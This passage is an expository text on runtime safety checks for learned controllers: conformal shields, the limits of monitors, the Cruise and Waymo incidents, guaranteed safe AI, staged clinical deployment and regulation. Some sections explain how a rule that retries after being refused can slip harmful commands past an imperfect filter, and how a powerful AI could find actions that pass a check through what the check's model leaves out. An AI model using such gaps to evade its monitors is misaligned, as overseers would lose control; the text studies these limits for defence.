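Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, combine these sets with a shield that allows an action only if it is acceptable in every state in the set. They tested it on a simulated robot that stood in for an aircraft following the centre line of a taxiway. The network had to choose among 15 states, each combining one of five distances from the line with one of three headings.

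Raising the coverage from 95% to 99% or 99.5% made the robot less likely to leave the taxiway or turn too far. But it also made the sets of estimates larger, so the shield often had no action left that was acceptable for every estimate in the set, and in the model this ended the run. At 95% coverage the robot completed more runs than one with an ordinary shield that used only the single best estimate, but at the higher levels it got stuck so often that it completed fewer. A real aircraft would need something safe to do when no acceptable action is left, such as stopping and calling a person.

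The guarantee requires the new images to come from the same distribution as the calibration images. Fog breaks this condition if all the calibration images show clear weather. The shield can also break it, because changing the robot's actions changes where the camera takes pictures. Scarbro and colleagues acknowledge that, because of this, they have not established the safety guarantee they want. They suggest collecting new calibration images with the shield running and repeating the process, but leave open whether this would be enough.

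Even when the condition holds, the 95% coverage is an average over all images. If 2% of images contain glare and the set misses the true state in every one of them, 97% coverage on the rest still gives 95% overall. A run of 30 images then contains 1.5 misses on average, and if the images with glare come one after another, the shield may be wrong for several seconds in a row.

### What a monitor cannot observe

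A monitor's output depends only on its inputs, so if a dangerous situation produces the same readings as a safe one, the monitor must treat them alike.

Suppose a distance sensor always reads 10 metres too far. As the car approaches an obstacle at 20 m/s, the measured gap shrinks by 10 metres every half-second, exactly as the model predicts, so the monitor finds no mismatch. The filter brakes when the reading is 40 metres, but the real gap is 30 metres, and the car hits the obstacle at 6.3 m/s even on a dry road. A second sensor with a different fault would reveal the error, but making the monitor on the first sensor more sensitive would not.

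Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, express this limit as an inequality. Consider an action that is safe in one state and unsafe in another. Let $m$ be the probability that the filter allows it in the unsafe state, and $b$ the probability that the filter blocks it in the safe one. Let $\delta$ measure how different the readings are in the two states, from 0 if they have the same distribution to 1 if they never overlap. Then

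$$m+b+\delta\ge1.$$

For example, suppose a filter decides whether a car can hold its speed on a road that may be icy. With no information about ice, $\delta=0$, so a filter that allows the action on 95% of dry roads must also allow it on at least 95% of icy ones. A warning light that comes on for 60% of icy roads and 5% of dry roads raises $\delta$ to 0.55. A filter that still blocks the action on only 5% of dry roads must then allow it on at least 40% of icy ones. Blocking whenever the light is on achieves this minimum.

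Collecting more readings helps only if some reading differs between the two states. If none does, engineers can prevent the dangerous state from arising, for example by closing the road in freezing weather. They can also restrict the car to actions that are safe in both states, or switch to the backup. Testing the brakes instead creates a reading that differs.

Wan and colleagues also identify an error that arises when a learned rule can try again after a refusal. Suppose a filter wrongly passes 5% of harmful commands. If the rule submits ten different harmful commands and the filter's errors are independent, the probability that at least one gets through is 40%. With 50 commands it is 92%. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend first working out the permitted actions from all the states consistent with the readings, without using the rule's proposals, so that the number of attempts makes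 no difference.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a company mostly owned by General Motors. Cruise (2024) filed a technical reconstruction with a California regulator. Exponent, an engineering firm Cruise had hired, wrote it from the car's own data. Times below are measured from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

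| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the pedestrian; the Cruise car is in the next lane at 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 s | The Cruise car begins to brake and steer |
| 0 s | It hits her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h) |
| 1.78 s | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 s | It moves off again to pull over, with her underneath |
| 5.8 s | A mismatch between the wheels' rotation triggers an immediate stop |
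| 8.8 s | It stops for good, about 20 feet (6 metres) further on |

Before the first impact, the software had detected and tracked both the pedestrian and the Nissan. It checked whether either would cross the car's path, but not what would happen if they hit each other. Exponent calls this omission a contributing factor. Exponent also concludes that a human driver would probably have hit her too, because avoiding contact would have required a braking command by the time she landed in the lane.

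The dragging had different causes. The car chose its response to a collision based on the last tracked position of whatever it had hit. By then, only the pedestrian's raised leg was visible to the lidar, the laser sensors that the collision system relied on. The software placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. The car was therefore supposed to stop in the outermost lane, away from moving traffic, instead of making the emergency stop it would have made after a frontal impact.

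The car was already in that lane, but the map mislabeled the lane's edge, so the software did not accept the position as a stopping place. Two errors about the current state, one in the tracking and one in the map, led to a backup action that was dangerous in the real situation. A wider gap to other road users would not have corrected either error.

Recognising her as a pedestrian would not have prevented the dragging either. The software treated any object the car hit, other than a vehicle, as a possible person, so Exponent rules out the unstable classification as a cause of the second movement. The software lacked her location, although a camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. It detected her legs briefly but did not track them.

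A malfunction check finally stopped the car because one rear wheel was turning differently from the others. A monitor can detect this kind of mismatch between expected and measured motion without identifying the cause. The check triggered after about four seconds of movement. A safer rule would have kept the car still after any impact with a possible person until someone had established where that person was. Staying still has its own risk, since a stationary car can be hit from behind, but this car had already stopped.

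Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. The software apparently worked as its designers intended, given the information it had. The public version leaves out the collision-detection thresholds and most of the rules for choosing a response, so outsiders cannot tell how confidently the software classified the impact as coming from the side, or what it would have done if it had treated the position as unknown.

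California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October. According to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, Cruise filed a recall on 7 November. Cruise said in the filing that a car's response to a collision depended on who else was involved, where the impact occurred and how severe it seemed, and that in some cases the car might try to pull over when it should stay where it was.

### Waymo cars in a closed freeway

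On 5 November 2026, three driverless Waymo taxis drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Waymo says the construction-zone entries caused no injuries or collisions (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, and Waymo also paused its freeway rides in other states.

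Waymo had already tried to fix this problem. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed in July, covers 3,871 vehicles and lists six April events in Phoenix in which cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered closed lanes by driving between the cones. Waymo restricted freeway driving, began updating the software on 16 June and started resuming freeway service on 25 June.

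According to the filing, the software put too much weight on avoiding other hazards "and/or" did not recognise the construction zone. A car that does not recognise the zone has a wrong estimate of its surroundings and needs better perception or better information about planned closures. Better perception would not help if the car recognises the zone but enters anyway to avoid something else, because the fault is then in how the software weighs hazards. The "and/or" leaves open how many of the cars had each fault.

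The update addressed both. It improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and made the car slow down when it might be in one. Slowing down is the most robust of these changes because it reduces harm even when the car is unsure where it is. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures and made it easier for remote staff to help.

The filing predates the November entries, so it can't explain them. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* quotes the DMV on what the cars did, and reports that it happened despite an earlier restriction and after corrective action. The article does not establish whether the cars failed to recognise the closure, gave it too little weight, or met a layout that the update did not cover. The patrol vehicles may have posed a different problem.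 A model that includes only ordinary traffic would represent police cars holding back freeway traffic as slow vehicles that it would be sensible to overtake. It is unknown whether Waymo's software interpreted them that way.

Seven cars made the same mistake on one day, which also shows how one omission can affect a whole fleet. Cars with the same software are likely to misjudge the same closure in the same way, so a second car arriving behind the first provides no independent check. According to CBS News, the ban will remain until Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations.

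### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

In 2024 a group that included David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell proposed a similar check for powerful general-purpose AI, which they called guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts: a model of how the AI's actions affect the world, a mathematical specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI meets the specification in that model. The guarantee can be a limit on the probability of harm rather than a promise of no harm.

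The best argument for the proposal is that the alternatives also rely on models, but less explicitly. A test shows what a system did in the cases tried, and extending that result to other cases requires an assumption about how they are related. Mitsch and Platzer likewise argue that for physical systems, without a model, neither tests nor proofs can predict anything beyond the cases examined. A capable AI may also encounter or create situations that no tester imagined. A proof covers every situation in the model, and other people can inspect its assumptions. The model does not have to predict exactly what will happen, as long as the outcomes it allows include the real one.

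Critics object that nobody can supply such a range for the harms that matter most. Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that proofs apply to symbols and not to the world, and that the most worrying threats involve systems too complex to model and measure in enough detail. Engineers can put limits on a car's braking, but nobody has comparable limits on what a new molecule will do in every human body, or on how a million people will react to a message. If the model includes every reaction that might be possible, the check will reject almost every action. If the model leaves some out, a powerful AI searching for actions that pass the check may find ones that cause harm through the missing reactions, just as planners exploit the errors of a learned world model.

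Learned models can also leave out what causes the harm. In their survey of world models, Wang and colleagues point out that two histories can lead to the same predicted reward but differ in a variable that determines which action is safe. A model trained to be useful for a task may discard that variable, and measuring its accuracy on the task will not show that the variable is missing.

Researchers have since tried to make the proposal depend less on a single model. In 2024, Bengio and others suggested that an AI guardrail should use many hypotheses about the world and judge each action by a pessimistic one that still fits the evidence. This resembles Fulton and Platzer's method, with probabilities in place of a strict list, and has a similar limitation: the bound on harm depends on the true hypothesis being among those considered. In 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit developing AI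 intended to assess risks without pursuing goals of its own. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set up a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, under Dalrymple in 2024, with plans to build tools for writing models, specifications and proofs, and to try them in areas such as energy networks.

Engineers can list most of the variables that matter for collision-avoidance tables or parts of a power grid, and such checks have exposed faults in the airliner system ACAS X. Listing them is much harder for open streets. Cruise's cars had driven more than five million miles before the San Francisco crash, yet their software had no adequate response to a person under the car. Even in closed settings, the verification programs described earlier fail on some small models, such as the quadrotor. Better provers will handle more of these models, but they can't identify which variable a model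 leaves out.

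## Trying the rule out in stages and deciding on release

Some omissions appear only when a rule is used on real patients or in real traffic. Developers can limit the harm by giving the rule authority gradually and deciding before each stage which results would make them stop.

Zhao orders the evidence for a learned treatment rule in six stages: defining the problem, finding out what the records can support, estimating the rule's value, stress testing, prospective evaluation, and monitoring after launch. The first four need only records and models. For prospective evaluation, Zhao recommends starting with replay and simulation, followed by tests at other hospitals, silent running, limited advice, and finally a controlled study. This order is based on judgement rather than experiment, but it avoids exposing patients to the rule before there is some evidence about it. Driving software can follow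 similar stages.

| Stage | Medicine | Driving | What it adds | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Run the rule on past records | Run the software on recorded drives | Finds missing inputs and forbidden actions cheaply | The rule often breaks the specification |
| Silent running | Compute doses from live data without showing them to staff | Plan a path while a person drives | Shows late or faulty data and how often the rule disagrees with people | Experts judge some disagreements dangerous |
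| Advice | A doctor may refuse each dose | A safety driver may take over | Shows how people respond to the rule | People let known errors through |
| Limited authority | Small dose changes without approval | Driverless trips at low speed on mapped streets | Shows the effects of the rule's own actions | More harm or more filter interventions than the model predicts |
| Controlled trial | Assign patients or wards at random | Compare crashes with those of human drivers on the same roads | Measures whether outcomes improve | Harm passes a limit set in advance |
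| Wider use | Add hospitals | Add cities | Reveals rarer harms and new conditions | Results drift away from those of the trial |

In silent running the patient receives the doctor's dose, so the outcome is not direct evidence about the rule's dose. If the two differ on 200 of 1,000 doses, specialists can review those 200, but they cannot observe what the rule's doses would have done. Developers can also use silent running to test the checking model, by having it predict glucose after each of the doctor's doses and comparing the prediction with the measurement. This tests the model only on doses that doctors choose.

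Giving the rule limited authority tests the doses it chooses itself. Suppose the checking model predicts that 2% of patients will have low glucose, and four of the first 50 do. If the prediction were right, the chance of four or more cases would be less than 2%, which is a good reason to stop. Repeating this test after every patient would cause more false alarms, so a trial with many interim checks needs a stricter threshold for stopping.

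Only a controlled trial shows whether patients do better than they would have without the rule. Festor and colleagues cite an alert for acute kidney injury that performed well on past records but worsened outcomes when it was used. A trial needs about 3,100 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 25% to 22%. For frequent, low-risk decisions, such as when to send a reminder to exercise, Zhao recommends micro-randomised trials, which assign each decision at random, so that one person supplies many comparisons. Randomising each decision would be unethical for many high-risk treatments.

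### Doctors as the last check

The advice stage is safe only if people refuse bad advice. In a study by Festor and colleagues, intensive care doctors said they would stop 83% of unsafe doses and 29% of safe ones. The study used a mock ward with a mannequin, working monitors, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor examined a patient, chose hourly doses of fluid and vasopressor, saw the advice and then chose again. The researchers said the AI had done well on past records but nobody had tested it prospectively. The first case always came with safe advice, to establish some trust.

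The doctors saw 76 unsafe recommendations, so the 83% figure has a margin of about eight percentage points either way. It rises to 92% if it includes cases where the doctor asked for a senior opinion. This assumes the senior colleague would reject the advice, although the senior doctors in the study stopped only 83% of unsafe doses themselves. In one of each doctor's two unsafe cases, the nurse made three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, switched from stopping an unsafe dose to accepting it.

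Eye-tracking data from 19 of the doctors show that they looked at the AI's screen more often when its advice was unsafe, but did not look more at its explanations or go back to the chart and monitor. They seem to have recognised extreme doses on sight without investigating them. If so, they would probably miss moderately wrong doses more often.

Conditions in the mock ward were also favourable. The doctors had no time pressure and made one decision per patient. A third of the advice was unsafe, whereas unsafe advice should be rare in a hospital, and people find it hard to stay alert for rare errors. If one recommendation in 100 were unsafe and doctors reacted as they did in the study, then out of 10,000 recommendations they would stop 83 of the 100 unsafe ones and about 2,870 of the 9,900 safe ones. Stopping a safe dose usually does little harm, because the doctor chooses another, but it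 loses much of any advantage the rule has.

A doctor at the bedside can notice things that the records omit, such as a patient who has stopped eating. Doctors can therefore catch some mistakes that the checking model misses because it lacks a variable. They are less likely to catch mistakes caused by an error in the chart, which misleads them as well as the rule. Letting doctors refuse a recommendation is therefore a reasonable second check behind a hard block on extreme doses, but it is too weak to be the only check.

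### Trials of learned insulin rules

The prospective evidence is strongest for insulin in type 2 diabetes. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (2023) describes a rule that learned by trial and error in a model of patients. After tests in simulation and a blinded comparison with doctors' doses, the researchers tried it on 16 hospital patients. Average daily glucose fell from 200 to 155 mg/dL, and nobody had severe low glucose. The trial had no control group, so it can't separate the rule's effect from that of ordinary hospital care. With only 16 patients, the true rate of severe low glucose could still be as high as 17%.

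Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, randomly assigned 149 patients at three Chinese hospitals to insulin doses recommended by a machine-learning system or chosen by senior specialists. Over five days, glucose was between 70 and 180 mg/dL for 76.4% of the time with the system and 73.6% with the specialists. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 2.7 percentage points worse with the system to 8.0 points better. The researchers had decided in advance to accept anything less than 6 points worse, and the system met that criterion.

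Nobody in either group had glucose below 40 mg/dL, but with 75 patients on the system, the true rate of such episodes could be up to 3.9%. The trial excluded people with severe heart, liver or kidney disease, severe infections or surgery during their stay. Ying and colleagues also point out that the trial did not cover patients on steroids or nutritional support, whose glucose is often harder to control.

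Physicians reviewed every recommendation and adopted 752 of 760 (98.9%). If they had refused safe advice as often as the doctors in the mock ward, they would have rejected about 220. Perhaps specialists agree more about insulin than about vasopressors, or perhaps these physicians reviewed the advice only lightly. The trial provides no way to tell which, because nobody planted errors for the physicians to find. Since they changed so little, the glucose results mostly reflect the system's own doses.

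Sepsis is further behind. Nguyen and colleagues concluded in May 2026 that most of the evidence for learned, individualised fluid treatment was still retrospective.

### The Epic sepsis model at four health systems

Many US hospitals use a model built into their Epic Systems record software to warn of sepsis. The model does not choose a treatment, but its history shows what local testing can reveal. Epic released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that in independent tests, the chance that the model ranked a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it ranged from 47%, slightly worse than a coin toss, to 83%.

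The first version used the same coefficients everywhere. One of its inputs was whether the patient had received antibiotics, which doctors often order because they already suspect an infection. An alert that depends on this input may arrive too late to help. The second version, released in 2022, is a different type of model that hospitals can tune on their own records.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the tuned version on 227,091 hospital visits.

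| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of ranking a patient with sepsis above one without | 82% | 85% | 90% | 92% |
| Alert score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts for each case within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

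The new version did better than the old one at all four health systems. But if Michigan had copied Emory's alert score of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. At a score of 14, the model caught 60%, leaving out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour and before a blood count was available. If those patients are counted as missed, it caught about 42% of Michigan's cases, although doctors may have recognised many of the others without it.

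The test could also have overstated the model's performance, because the definition of sepsis depended partly on whether doctors ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt those orders. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the new version was introduced, which suggests that the effect was small. Running both versions without showing doctors the alerts would have avoided the problem, but the hospitals already relied on them. The study did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

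In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one. A hospital on the old version can't rely on results for the new one.

### A safety case for a dosing rule

Before release, someone has to decide whether this evidence is enough. A safety case, like the one AMLAS produces, sets out the argument so others can challenge it. For a rule that depends on a checking model, the case should state the claim, the evidence, the assumptions about the model, and a condition that would void each assumption.

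This sketch for an insulin rule uses invented figures. The claim is that when the rule raises a dose for an adult on a general ward, glucose falls below 54 mg/dL within eight hours in at most 1% of cases. The evidence includes a verified filter, simulations, silent running and a trial of 299 raised doses, each in a different patient, with no such fall. A trial with no such falls needs at least 299 doses to support the claim with 95% confidence.

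| Assumption | Evidence for it | Condition that voids it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model predicts the lowest glucose to within 15 mg/dL for 95% of raised doses | Predictions compared with measurements in the trial | More than 8 larger errors in a batch of 100 raised doses | The rule may no longer raise doses |
| Patients respond to insulin like those in the trial | Age, weight and kidney function of trial patients | Steroids, tube feeding or kidney failure | A doctor sets the dose |
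| The record contains all active insulin | Audit of the pump's log | A gap in the log or insulin brought from home | No increases for eight hours |
| The sensor reads at most 10 mg/dL too high | Paired blood tests | A new type of sensor or a failed calibration | Return to silent running |
| A nurse can treat low glucose within 15 minutes | Timed drills on the ward | Too few nurses on duty, or use at home | Standard doses only |

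If the true error rate is still 5%, about 6% of batches will exceed the limit of eight errors by chance. If the rate has doubled to 10%, about 68% will. A lower limit would reveal the increase sooner but also cause more needless stops.

If a condition makes an assumption invalid, the software should block the action rather than rely on a penalty in training to discourage it. Zhao gives the same advice for absolute clinical limits.

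Each condition must also be something staff or software can observe. The hospital's computer can detect a steroid prescription, but not an uneaten meal. The team can add a step in which a nurse records meals, or narrow the claim to patients whose meals someone records. People outside the development team should look for assumptions missing from the table. For Cruise's cars, one such assumption was that the software would correctly locate a person after a collision.

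### What regulators require

In the United States, the first question for medical software is whether it counts as a device. FDA's nonbinding guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four conditions that Congress set in law for software not to count as one. The software must not process medical images or signals, and it must work from ordinary medical information. It must support a health professional's decision without directing it, and the professional must be able to review the basis for its advice independently.

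A rule that doses insulin from a continuous glucose monitor is a device, because the FDA treats a stream of readings as a signal pattern. A rule that gives urgent advice on vasopressors is also likely to be a device, because the FDA considers a professional making a time-critical decision unlikely to have time to review the advice independently. Software that reads a hospital patient's daily blood tests and suggests several options for intravenous fluids may not be a device. The hospital then can't count on an FDA review, so it has more reason to test the software itself.

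The guidance says that automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion, increases when a decision is urgent. But the doctors in the mock ward had plenty of time and still did not study the explanations more closely when the advice was unsafe. Giving doctors the information to review advice does not prove that they review it. The FDA notes that some developers may need usability tests, and planted errors would make these tests more informative.

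Manufacturers generally need a new FDA submission for a software change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, as McDermott Will & Emery's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Devices* explains. They can avoid repeated submissions with a predetermined change control plan, which FDA reviews with the original device. According to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely impact. A plan for an insulin rule might allow retraining on new records with the same inputs and dose limits, but it would not cover extending the rule to children unless it included that change.

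For aircraft, the industry standard ASTM F3269 covers run-time monitors with a trusted recovery function, similar to those in the Simplex architecture. It is voluntary, and a manufacturer that follows it still has to satisfy the aviation authority.

The United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted global rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the proposed technical regulation, which requires manufacturers to run a safety management system, test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, document a safety case, and monitor and report on their vehicles after release.

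According to a GlobalAutoRegs session report, these rules rely more on the safety case and on monitoring than on fixed pass-or-fail tests. Fixed tests are easier to enforce, but a manufacturer can tune its software to pass them, and they can't include every situation on the road. A safety case can cover more, provided the assessor has the skill and access to find its weak points. A June 2026 amendment proposal would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools, which would help assessors see what the checking model leaves out.

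### When to repeat the check

After a change, developers need to repeat whichever checks depended on the thing that changed.

| Change | What may still hold | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained rule behind the same filter | The proof of the filter | Replay, silent running and the count of filter interventions |
| New hospital or city | Proofs about the model | Comparison of the model with local patients or roads, and alert thresholds |
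| New sensor | The equations of motion or physiology | Error limits and calibration |
| New brakes or insulin pump | Tests of the sensors | The model of the machine, its delays and the safety envelope |
| New standard treatment | Measurements of how a drug acts | Estimates of the rule's benefit over current practice |

Replaying old cases shows how much a retrained rule has changed. If it gives a different dose in three of 1,000 cases, specialists can examine those three closely. Even though the other 997 doses match, the old trial's results do not fully apply to the new rule, because one different dose can lead to situations that never arose under the old one. An average score is even less reassuring, as the planner updates approved in *ContinualDrive* showed.

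Conditions can also change while the software stays the same. Zhao recommends monitoring the rule's actions, outcomes in different groups of patients, refusals by staff and the quality of the data. A substantial change in any of these should lead to a review, a return to the previous version or a new prospective test. Going back is safe only if the previous version still works with the current sensors and patients, so developers should keep testing it.

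If doctors refused 10% of the rule's doses in the first month and 1% a year later, the rule may have improved, or the doctors may have stopped checking. Showing doctors simulated cases with known errors would help to tell which.
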